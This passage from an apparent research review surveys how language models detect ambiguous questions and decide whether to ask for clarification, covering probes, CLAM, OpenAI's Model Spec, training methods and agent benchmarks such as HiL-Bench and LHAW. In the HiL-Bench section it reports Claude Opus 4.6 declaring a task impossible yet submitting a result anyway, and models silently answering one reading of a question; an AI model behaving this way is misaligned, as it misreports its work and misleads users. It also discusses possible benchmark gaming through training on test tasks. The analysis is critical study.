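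Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that a model with unlimited training data would match these frequencies. The results of Yang and colleagues are therefore more relevant to a system that only has to avoid wrong answers. The theoretical point still holds, because an even split between two answers is not enough to determine whether both are right.

### Reading ambiguity from internal activity

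Asking for clarifications requires generating many extra answers, so several researchers have looked for ambiguity in the model's hidden states instead. Staliūnaitė and colleagues compared uncertainty scores with hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA. Six uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy and iterative prompting, each detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.54 or 0.55. A classifier trained on hidden states from the end of the answer reached 0.71 to 0.73, depending on the layer.

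One possible reason for the gap is that a model may answer the most common reading of a question every time. The samples then agree even though the question is ambiguous, while the hidden states may still contain traces of the other reading. The advantage did not carry over to trivia, where hidden states scored 0.54 to 0.56, about the same as the uncertainty scores. However, a language model produced the ambiguity labels for trivia, so they may be less reliable.

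Staliūnaitė and colleagues then used predicted ambiguity to improve the detection of wrong answers. Semantic entropy is a good warning on clear questions but a weak one on ambiguous questions, where error rates vary much less with the score. They therefore trained one error predictor for each type and combined them:

$$\text{error score} = (1-a)\,E_{\text{clear}} + a\,E_{\text{ambiguous}}$$

Here $a$ is the predicted probability that the question is ambiguous. If $a$ is 0.3, the predictor for ambiguous questions has a weight of 30%. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B as a prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if the system withholds answers at random and 1 if it withholds all the wrong ones first.

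| Questions and score | Score alone | With predicted ambiguity | With true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA, all six scores | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| AmbigQA, iterative prompting | 0.014 | 0.078 | 0.058 |
| Trivia, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| Trivia, all six scores | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |
| Trivia, iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |

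Predicted ambiguity helped in every row, with large gains for semantic entropy. But in most rows it helped more than the true labels did, which is strange if the benefit comes from knowing which questions are ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes/no label. That could explain part of the difference, but on trivia, iterative prompting improved from 0.204 to 0.568 with predicted ambiguity and not at all with the true labels. The ambiguity classifier's predictions probably also reflect how hard a question is. The small gain for all six scores together, from 0.555 to 0.571 on AmbigQA, is therefore a better estimate of what ambiguity itself adds. Even this may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose their settings on the same questions they used to report results.

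A probe for ambiguity may also respond to wording. Staliūnaitė and colleagues point to an earlier study in which a probe had to distinguish original questions from clarified versions. Its signal was strongest in the early layers, which mostly process individual words, so the probe may have learned the typical wording of clarified questions.

### A medical test

The same concern applies to a study with much higher scores. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks medical questions before answering them. A user might ask "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" without mentioning their age or other conditions, but the safe answer depends on those details.

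To get training data, the researchers had a language model such as GPT-4o rewrite clear questions from three medical datasets by removing important details, replacing specific descriptions with vague ones or introducing mild contradictions. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish the originals from the rewrites, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was 0.89 to 1.00, compared with 0.45 to 0.62 for semantic entropy. The probe added almost no delay, while semantic entropy took 10 to 26 seconds per question.

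Human reviewers confirmed that the rewrites were ambiguous and stayed on topic. But every ambiguous question was a rewrite and every clear one was an original, so the probe could also have told them apart by length or by the rewriting model's style. The probe still worked on a medical dataset it had not seen in training, but that dataset was built with the same rewriting process. A fairer test would include rewrites that keep all the details. The AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73 on AmbigQA, whose questions come from real searches, is probably closer to what a probe would achieve with ordinary users.

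Liu and colleagues also tested whether clarification improves the answers. When the probe flagged a vague question, they replaced it with the clear original, as if the user had supplied all the missing details. Accuracy rose by 4.8 to 17.5 percentage points, or 9.5 on average. Real users may not know the missing details or think to mention them, so the gain in practice could well be smaller.

This experiment used only the vague questions, so a system that asked for clarification every time would have done at least about as well. The accuracy gain therefore shows that the missing details matter, but not whether the system asks only when needed. The probe also measures only how a question is worded, so it won't detect when a patient clearly describes the wrong condition.

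### The boundary depends on the context

Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty semantic entropy measures. Hou and colleagues and Walha and colleagues treat it as total uncertainty, while Tomov and colleagues test it as an estimate of the epistemic part. Under the standard formula, which attributes only disagreement between models to missing knowledge, the entropy of a single model's answers would be aleatoric. Ou and colleagues consider the division into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty too crude for language models, and classify semantic entropy by the source of its randomness, which is the token probabilities and the sampling. A claim that a method "measures epistemic uncertainty" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

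The division also depends on the information available. Liang and colleagues give the example of two classes that overlap when a classifier has only one measurement of each object. No amount of training would separate them, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. A second measurement may separate them completely, and the classifier could then learn to resolve any remaining uncertainty.

Similarly, if the system can open the veterinary records for the dog in the prednisone question, it can look up the missing weight instead of asking the owner. "Who is the president of this country?" also stops being ambiguous if the system has the user's location. Before asking a clarifying question, a system should therefore check the conversation and any records it has permission to read.

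## Recognizing ambiguous questions and deciding whether to ask

If neither the conversation nor the available records make clear what a question means, the system must either interrupt the user to ask what they meant or risk answering the wrong question. This choice comes up often because many questions people type into search engines have several answers.

### How common ambiguous questions are

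For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers to search English Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each of 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. If the workers found more than one answer, they wrote a slightly edited question for each, so that every edited question had only one answer. Two workers did this separately for each development and test question, and a third checked and merged their work unless their answers matched exactly.

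About 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions had more than one answer. For example, the question of when the first Harry Potter film came out seems clear, but the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November.

The share of questions found to be ambiguous depends on how hard people look. Only one worker reviewed each training question, and workers found 47% of them ambiguous. Even two workers given the same question often listed different answers, with an average F1 of 60.8 out of 100. F1 falls when a list contains wrong answers or omits right ones. The test set also contains more difficult questions than ordinary searches do. Many people who ask about the Harry Potter film would be happy with either date, so a clarifying question may be worthwhile for far fewer than half of these questions.

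*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) sorts the ambiguities in this dataset into six main kinds. The identity example below, about tackles in American football, comes from Min and colleagues.

| Kind | Question | What is open |
|---|---|---|
| Time | "Who was the president?" | The year |
| Identity | "How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career?" | Clay Matthews Jr. (69.5) or Clay Matthews III (91.5) |
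| Version | "Who played Annie?" | The 1982, 1999 or 2014 version |
| Scope | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" | A continent, a front or a single battle |
| Place | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" | The US or the UK |
| Wording | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" | A literal translation or the flower used as a symbol |

*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates questions like "Who won?", which anyone can see are incomplete, from those whose ambiguity shows only to someone who knows the facts. A model can respond to "Who won?" with a generic request for more detail, but to ask a useful question about the Harry Potter film, it has to know that there were two dates.

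Standard tests of question answering also contain many underspecified questions. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a small Qwen model to label questions from four such tests. The model flagged as underspecified 15.9% of the questions from TriviaQA and 53.4% of those from FRAMES, whose questions take several steps to answer.

These are rough estimates, because the classifier matched human labels only 71% to 77% of the time. If it wrongly flagged one clear question in five, the estimate would be 20% even for a test with no underspecified questions. Some of its reasons are also doubtful. One FRAMES question asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed a certain composer's father. The classifier flagged it because the cause of death is disputed, which the user could not clear up.

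Huang and colleagues also had language models rewrite the flagged questions to be specific. On Google searches, the rewrites raised GPT-4o's F1 from 37.0 to 57.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 38.8 to 50.0. The rewriting models had access to the correct answers, so these gains are an upper limit on what clarification could achieve.

### Four ways to respond

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives the example "What are some popular colleges in Rochester?" The user could mean Rochester in New York or in Minnesota. An assistant has four main options:

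| Response | Reply | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a reading silently | Colleges in New York | A user who meant Minnesota may not notice |
| State the assumption | Colleges in New York, with a note that the assistant assumed New York | A wrong guess costs the user another message |
| Answer every reading | Colleges in both cities | The reply gets long if there are many readings |
| Ask | "New York or Minnesota?" | Every user has to send another message |

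When a model picks one reading of an ambiguous question without saying so, the problem is hard to catch later because the answer can be true. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, using questions about Indian mutual funds. Over three years, one fund returned 14.72% a year to investors in its Direct plan and 13.97% to those in its Regular plan, which has higher fees. Either figure answers a question about "the fund's return", but on an investment of one million rupees they differ by about 29,300 rupees after three years. When GPT-6.1 Sol was used to judge answers, it passed 42 of 52 that had silently chosen one reading of a vague question, even though it was given the data and a description of what each field meant.

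Researchers disagree about whether a model should answer every reading of an ambiguous question or ask the user which one they meant. Min and colleagues designed their task around answering every reading, so that users get a complete reply at once. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) instead proposes asking, and provides 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a clarifying question.

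Yadav and colleagues prefer that an assistant handle ambiguous questions in a fixed order. It should first use what it knows about the user. If that doesn't resolve the ambiguity, it should answer, stating its assumption and naming the alternatives. It should ask only if it has no basis for an answer.

Listing every reading isn't entirely neutral, because the order of the data can affect which reading comes first. When models gave the returns of both plans, the plan in the first column of the data came first in 130 of 145 answers. Swapping the columns usually swapped the order in the answer. Yadav and colleagues did not test whether readers rely more on the first figure.

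### A pipeline that detects, asks and answers

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022), in *CLAM*, built an early system that lets a language model choose between answering and asking. It needs no extra training, only a different prompt for each step:

1. The model sees a few questions marked as ambiguous or clear, followed by the user's question. The probability it gives to "True" for "This question is ambiguous" is the ambiguity score.
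2. If the score is low, the model answers.
3. If the score is high, the software adds a line saying that a clarifying question is necessary, and the model writes one.
4. The user replies, and the model answers with the whole exchange in its prompt.

To test CLAM, Kuhn and colleagues wrote vague versions of 200 trivia questions. "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?", for example. A second language model played the user and could see the clear version. A correct answer earned one point, or 0.8 if the system had first asked a needless question. The table gives the results as percentages:

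| System | Score with the penalty | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Default model | 34.25 | 34.25 |
| Model told to ask if the question is ambiguous | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Always asks | 48.25 | 53.5 |
| CLAM | 54.4 | 54.75 |

Telling the model to ask when necessary barely helped. Asking every time did almost as well as CLAM when needless questions carried no penalty, so CLAM's advantage is mainly that it asks less often. The size of the penalties implies that CLAM asked a needless question before a correct answer in about 2% of all cases, compared with 26% for the system that always asked.

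This test of detection was easy because a missing name is obvious from the wording. Kuhn and colleagues avoided AmbigQA's questions because recognizing their ambiguities requires much more factual knowledge.

### Recognizing ambiguity without asking

Kuhn and colleagues noticed that models could detect ambiguous questions if prompted to, but hardly ever asked for clarification otherwise. Su and Cardie measured this gap in ten models, using 575 ambiguous and 425 clear questions from AmbigQA. In one test, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In the other, they simply answered it, and another model checked whether the reply contained a clarifying question. The table shows six of the ten models:

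| Model | Ambiguous questions recognized | Clear questions called ambiguous | Asked on ambiguous questions | Asked on clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

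Eight of the ten models recognized about 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions, but none asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of them. The second prompt told the models to answer, which may explain part of this gap. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask less often. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%.

Su and Cardie describe the models as "knowing but not showing", but the second column makes the "knowing" look weak. Qwen2.5 14B called 69.7% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68.2% of the clear ones, so its judgments barely distinguished the two. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have done so for about 725 of the 1,000 questions, about 263 of them clear. It would therefore have done badly on the agenda's second test, asking only when needed. Some of these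 "clear" questions may have readings that the crowdworkers missed, so the true number of false alarms could be lower. Such models would still need to judge ambiguity more accurately, as well as act on their judgments.

### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2023 to 2025. Yadav and colleagues tested several newer ones in October 2026. In one experiment, they gave the model a question and a single number whose label did not make clear what it measured. One question asked for the net inflow into a category of funds, but the number, labeled only "growth", was the month's change in assets. GPT-4.1 reported it as the net inflow, an answer 2.9 times too high.

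Each row of the table covers 162 answers. In 126 of these, the figure was not the one requested, so the model should have pointed out the problem or asked for clarification.

| Model | Asked the user (of 162) | Pointed out the problem or asked (of 126) | Wrong (of 126) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B combined | 1 | 18 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 12 | 99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 43 | 88 | 38 |

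GPT-6.1 Sol asked a clarifying question in 27% of its answers, far more often than any model in Su and Cardie's study, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Gemini 3.8 Flash did no better than the older models, so newer models don't always do better.

Models did better when they received clearly labeled figures for every reading of the question. In this experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol always pointed out what the question left open, while five other models made 140 of the 149 silent choices. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also scored the answers, and the results include only answers on which their scores agreed. If every disagreement counted as a silent choice, the rate of silent choices in answers that used tools would be up to 10% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 30% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

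The best recent models thus seem to handle many ambiguous questions by naming the alternatives, which often makes a clarifying question unnecessary. But Yadav and colleagues chose questions likely to cause trouble, so their results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Full Fact's findings on rules that differ within the UK suggest that people still encounter the problem.

### When a question is worth asking

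The 2016 agenda wanted systems to ask "only when necessary" but did not say when that is. A simple cost comparison gives one answer. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's preferred reading is the intended one, $C$ the cost of answering the wrong reading, and $c$ the cost of asking. Answering immediately has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$. If the user's reply settles the matter, asking costs $c$. The system should therefore ask when

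$$(1-p)\,C > c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{C}$$

Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10 and asking a question carries a penalty of 1, so the confidence cut-off for answering is 90%. At 70% confidence, answering has an expected penalty of 3, so the system should ask. At 95%, the expected penalty is 0.5, so it should answer.

Stating the assumption can make answering better than asking. If the note lets the user correct a wrong guess, reducing the loss from 10 to 2, answering at 70% confidence has an expected loss of 0.6, which is less than the loss from asking. This works only if the user reads the note and can still undo the mistake, so it wouldn't help after an assistant has sent an email to the wrong person.

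Asking is also less useful if the model lacks the knowledge to answer the clarified question. Let $p$ now be the chance that an immediate answer is right, and $q$ the chance that an answer is right after the user has replied. If $C$ is the penalty for a wrong answer and $c$ is the penalty for asking, the system should ask when $(q-p)C > c$. With $p$ at 70%, $q$ at 75% and $C$ at 10, the expected benefit of asking is 0.5, so the system shouldn't ask if $c$ is 1.

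The rule needs calibrated probabilities. If a model is 95% confident in readings that are right only 70% of the time, it will answer when it should ask. Even with perfect calibration, the rule allows some errors, so it fails the agenda's third test. Ruling out serious mistakes would require a penalty for errors so high that the system asks unless it is practically certain.

Yadav and colleagues' results show that whether a model should ask depends on how bad a needless question is compared with a wrong answer. They had a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, check what each figure measured before answering. On the poorly labeled data, wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but questions to the user rose from 1 to 33, and plainly correct answers fell from 11 to 0. The model also asked in 21 of 53 cases where the data contained enough to answer. Across both kinds of data, the check was the best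 policy only if a needless question was between half as bad as a wrong answer and about equally bad. If needless questions were less bad than that, always asking would have been better.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec similarly advises an assistant to weigh how serious a wrong assumption would be against the inconvenience of asking a question. The assistant should first look for the missing information in the conversation or trusted sources. If it can't find it there, it should usually attempt the task anyway and say what further information would help, unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear.

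On the Rochester question, OpenAI wants the assistant to assume New York and say so, and counts a clarifying question as a violation. If a user asks for help with a Valentine's card for her husband, the assistant should ask what she has in mind, because a generic card would be of little use. If a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, the assistant should ask for the name of the medication, since a wrong guess could be dangerous.

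The rule about how much trouble a wrong guess would cause explains these cases fairly well, but another of OpenAI's examples is harder to explain. For "Who's on the roster of the giants?", the assistant should ask which team the user means, unless it already knows that they support, say, the San Francisco Giants. A wrong roster is about as easy to correct as a wrong list of colleges. Presumably the assistant should ask here because none of the three teams called the Giants is a safe enough guess.

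OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026, and the changes listed in *Model Release Notes* (2026) don't mention clarifying questions. The notes describe the Model Spec as a statement of intended behavior, so it isn't evidence of what the models do.

### Choosing the question

Some clarifying questions are much more useful than others. Suppose a user asks who played Annie, and the model gives a 50% chance that they mean the 2014 version, and 25% each to those of 1982 and 1999. The uncertainty about the version, measured in bits (entropy with base-2 logarithms), is

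$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 2 = 1.5 \text{ bits}$$

A question's expected information is the average amount by which its answer reduces this uncertainty. Asking only about the 2014 version has two equally likely answers. A "yes" would leave no uncertainty, while a "no" would leave 1 bit, because the two remaining versions are equally likely. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.5 bits, down from 1.5, so the question's expected information is 1 bit.

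The last column of the table gives the expected total penalty if each question adds 1 and an error adds 10. The system asks again after an inconclusive reply.

| Clarifying question | Expected information | Uncertainty left on average | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you mean the 2014 version?" | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 1.5 |
| "Do you mean the 1982 version?" | 0.81 bits | 0.69 bits | 1.75 |
| "Do you mean the 1982, 1999 or 2014 version?" | 1.5 bits | 0 bits | 1 |

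All three are much better than guessing 2014 immediately, which has an expected loss of 5. Naming every version is best here, but a list becomes tedious if the question has many readings.

A system should ask the question that most reduces its expected loss, which is not always the most informative question, because some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose a user asks whether they can take ibuprofen, and there is a 2% chance that they have a kidney disease that makes it dangerous. Asking about the disease yields only 0.14 bits of information. But if the harm counts as a loss of 1,000 and asking counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss from not asking is 20, so the question is clearly worthwhile.

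### Training models to ask

The usual way of training assistants may discourage questions. In RLHF, people typically compare two possible replies without seeing how the conversation would continue. A complete answer then tends to look better than a clarifying question, even if it answers the wrong reading. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest judging the first reply by what happens later:

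1. The model proposes several clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Each correct answer in the dataset stands for a simulated user who expects that answer. These users reply to the clarifying questions.
3. The model gives each user a final answer.
4. The score of the first reply is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.
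5. The model learns to prefer replies with higher scores.

If two users mean different films, for example, a direct answer can satisfy only one of them and scores 0.5, while a good clarifying question can score 1. If both users expect the same answer and the model knows it, the question and the direct answer both score 1, so the model learns to answer directly.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on AmbigQA. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, with F1 out of 100:

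| Version | Average number of model turns | F1, clear questions | F1, ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 1 | 31.2 | 19.2 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 2 | 37.6 | 26.5 |
| Always asks, trained on ratings of single replies | 2 | 36.2 | 26.7 |
| Always asks, trained on later outcomes | 2 | 42.9 | 31.7 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on later outcomes | 1.57 | 35.2 | 25.1 |

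Training on later outcomes made the questions more useful, while training on ratings of single replies made hardly any difference. Surprisingly, asking also raised the score on clear questions, from 31.2 to as much as 42.9, possibly because the simulated user knows the expected answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but others could still hint at it. Real users usually don't know the answer, so the gains may be smaller in practice.

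The models learned much less about when to ask. The Llama 2 version's decisions matched the human labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often but at random. A separate classifier reached 59.0%, but using it to decide when to ask made the final answers slightly worse. This may be because whether asking helps depends partly on whether the model can use the reply, which ambiguity labels don't measure.

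People also leave out preferences, for example when they ask for a pasta recipe without saying they are vegetarian. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to ask about such preferences. A second model played users with invented personalities that the Mistral model couldn't see. GPT-4, which could see them, wrote an ideal response for each user and task. The Mistral model held ten conversations for each user and task, and the researchers kept the one that made the ideal response most probable. They then trained the model on the selected conversations and repeated the process.

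After two rounds, the trained model's responses beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. When the researchers trained it only on the questions, it got worse at answering, so they also trained it on its final responses.

This method teaches a model what to ask but gives it little reason to stop asking, because the simulated users always reply and the reward ignores the time they spend. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each question would bring the training closer to the rule of asking only when the expected benefit outweighs the burden on the user, but someone would have to estimate how much an interruption burdens a real user.

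## Agents that find gaps in their instructions during a task

An interruption is more disruptive when the user has left the model to work alone. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a code editor, a database or a web browser, to carry out a task over dozens or hundreds of steps. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spends 30 steps on a quarterly report before finding out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar ones. Asking at step two could have prevented the wasted work.

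An agent can't always ask about gaps early in a task, because some appear only after it opens the files. The files may also contain the answer, which makes a question unnecessary. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists three drawbacks of asking: the person has to switch attention, the task waits for a reply, and too many questions reduce trust in the agent.

### HiL-Bench

In April 2026, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at the data company Scale AI released *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which tests whether agents notice gaps in their instructions. They took 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks from existing benchmarks and planted three to five gaps in each, for a total of 1,131.

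| Kind of gap | Share | Example from a database task |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | Count the "quick pit stops", with no time limit given |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | Include only "countries in the Middle East", which people define differently |
| Contradiction | 22% | Report on northern California schools, but the schools named are in the south |

Each gap had to be realistic and had to prevent a correct result until someone filled it. The missing detail could not appear in the files or be something an experienced developer could guess, which ruled out common defaults such as retrying a failed connection three times. Human reviewers checked each task in five or six rounds, and Scale also ran two automatic checks. Reference models that could not ask questions could pass no more than 5% of the time. When given all the missing details, at least one model had to pass about 90%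 of the time.

Most of the gaps show up only once the agent starts working. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and the business documents, but 11% when it had only the task description. Most detectors for ambiguous questions read only the user's request, so they would probably miss most of these gaps too.

The agent can question a simulated human, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that is given a list of the planted gaps. If a question targets one of the gaps, the model returns the exact answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A very broad question counts as irrelevant, and a question that covers two gaps gets the answer to only one. In a comparison with human labels, 97% of the questions the Llama model accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant questions.

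Trinh and colleagues score the questions with Ask-F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of questions that target a gap, with recall $R$, the share of gaps the agent asks about:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. If it had found the same four gaps with five questions, its precision, recall and Ask-F1 would all be 80%. An agent that asks one question that finds a gap and then stops has a precision of 100%, a recall of 20% and an Ask-F1 of 33%.

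The next table shows how the four original models did. A model passes a task if at least one of three runs succeeds, a measure called Pass@3. The last two columns cover both kinds of task.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, must decide what to ask | Code, full information | Code, must decide what to ask | Gaps found | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 18% | 28% |
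| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 25% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 48% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 49% | 44% |

Across both kinds of task, Trinh and colleagues measured pass rates of 75% to 89% when the models had full information and 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask. The drop is steep partly because a task fails if the agent misses even one gap, so an agent can find most gaps and still fail most tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in database tasks, which have about four each. If it had an independent 61% chance of finding each gap, it would find all four in about 14% of runs, and at least one of three runs would do so in about 36% of tasks, which is close to its actual pass rate of 39%.

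The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models tended to act on wrong assumptions. For example, GPT-5.4 had to find badges for mentorship but searched for badges of any kind. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that a task was impossible and submitted a result anyway. Trinh and colleagues report this for 45% of one class of its failures, but that is 9 of 20 cases, all from runs in which it had nobody to ask. When it could ask, the figure was 8 of 20.

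### The leaderboard in December 2026

Scores have risen a lot since then. In early December 2026, the top two models on the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* were Muse Wonder 1.0 and Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model | Pass@3 in the paper | Ask-F1 in the paper | Score on the ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 | 28 | 4.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 34 | 9.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 43 | 35.33 |
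| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 44 | 38.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 53 | 39.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27 | 42 | 41.67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 65.32 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 77.33 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | – | – | 79.67 |

The ranked list doesn't label its metric, but the scores of the two weakest models show that it must be Pass@3. GPT-5.4, for instance, scores 9.67 on the list, close to its Pass@3 of 9 and far from its Ask-F1 of 34.

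Claude Opus 4.6 scores 14 points higher on the list than in the paper, and Scale Labs doesn't explain why. The listed score of 38.33% can't come from the 150 database tasks alone, because it would equal 57.5 tasks, whereas it is exactly 115 of all 300. Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference, since the margin of error is less than 6 points and three other models rose by 11 to 15 points. The most likely explanation is that Scale reran some models with a changed setup and kept the old scores for others, such as GPT-5.4.

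The commentary beside the list is older than most of the entries and still lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model, with 24%. The spring's best models score 38% to 42% on the current list, which is a fairer baseline for measuring progress. The top score has roughly doubled from that baseline.

Pass@3 is also a generous measure. A model that passes 80% of tasks with three attempts could succeed in as few as 41% of single runs, and a user normally gets one run. Muse Wonder 1.0 failed a fifth of the tasks in all three runs, so it is far from meeting the 2016 agenda's third test, making no serious mistakes. Even a perfect score wouldn't guarantee that, because a guarantee requires a proof about how often an agent must ask. The ranked list also can't show whether a model meets the second test, asking only when needed, because needless questions don't lower Pass@3. Ask-F1 would show whether the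 newer models ask better questions or just more of them, but the list doesn't include it.

### How much of the rise could come from training

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) showed in *HiL-Bench* that a model can learn to do well on this kind of test. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open model, on 120 tasks of one kind, either database or programming, and tested it on 30 others. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on programming tasks, and pass rates rose too. Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, though by less.

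If 120 tasks are enough for gains of this size, a developer could raise its score considerably by training on the 200 tasks that Scale has published, or on similar ones of its own. Scale Labs allows a model on its leaderboards only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. But the HiL-Bench leaderboard includes seven Claude models, so the rule evidently doesn't stop a developer from entering repeatedly. It also couldn't prevent a developer from training on its own similar tasks.

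Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the rise comes from such training. Some of it is probably real improvement, since the skill carried over between two different kinds of work. But the reward in this experiment also affects how readily the model learns to ask questions. In a task with four gaps, finding one earns 0.3 points immediately and 0.25 at the end, while a miss loses 0.1, so a question raises the expected score if it has more than about a 15% chance of hitting a gap. Under the cost rule for asking, that threshold suits a very patient user.

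*PersonaCUABench* (2026) has agents operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities, who often leave requirements unsaid. On information-finding tasks, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of cases. Of the 609 questions asked across all models, 24% concerned something the user had left out, and 53% concerned something the user had already said. GPT-6 Astra passes 65% of HiL-Bench tasks, so a high HiL-Bench score doesn't mean that an agent asks readily elsewhere.

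### Gaps that matter and gaps that don't

Every scored task in HiL-Bench has at least three gaps, so an agent never has to recognize that nothing important is missing. LHAW covers this case. Pu and colleagues had a language model divide the instructions of well-specified tasks into pieces and remove one or two of them. The removed pieces fall into four groups:

| Group | Instruction with a gap | What is missing |
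|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Write the summary." | What to summarize, for whom, and at what length |
| Constraint | "Book a reasonable flight." | The budget |
| Input | "Use the latest dataset." | Which dataset, and where it is |
| Context | "Send the report to the team." | Which team, and by email or chat |

The researchers then ran agents on each version several times to see whether the gap mattered. Of the 285 versions they kept, 121 are outcome-critical, meaning the agents always failed. Another 94 are divergent, meaning the results varied from run to run. The remaining 70 are benign, because the agents reliably worked out what was missing, so asking about the gap would waste the user's time.

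Removing words can also create a different task with no gap in it. "Find all users between 18 and 34" becomes "Find all users", which is clear on its own. Pu and colleagues rightly filtered out such cases, since no agent could notice that the age limit was missing. When a real user forgets to mention an age limit, only a check of the result can reveal the omission.

Letting models ask for missing information recovered much, but not all, of the lost performance. On a set of tasks that require outside tools and data services, Claude Opus 4.5 passed every task with complete instructions. With one piece of the instructions missing, it passed 60.5% of tasks when it couldn't ask questions and 73.7% when it could ask a simulated user. With two pieces missing, it passed 38.7% and 80.6%. GPT-5.2 gained more than Opus 4.5 from asking when one piece was missing (24 percentage points against 13) and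 slightly less when two were missing (37 against 42). Overall, though, GPT-5.2 asked too many questions, while the Gemini models asked too few.

Making a detail vague could be more harmful than deleting it. When the researchers replaced a file name with "the file", agents often made a confident wrong guess, but deleting the reference could make the gap easier to notice.

### When an answer still helps

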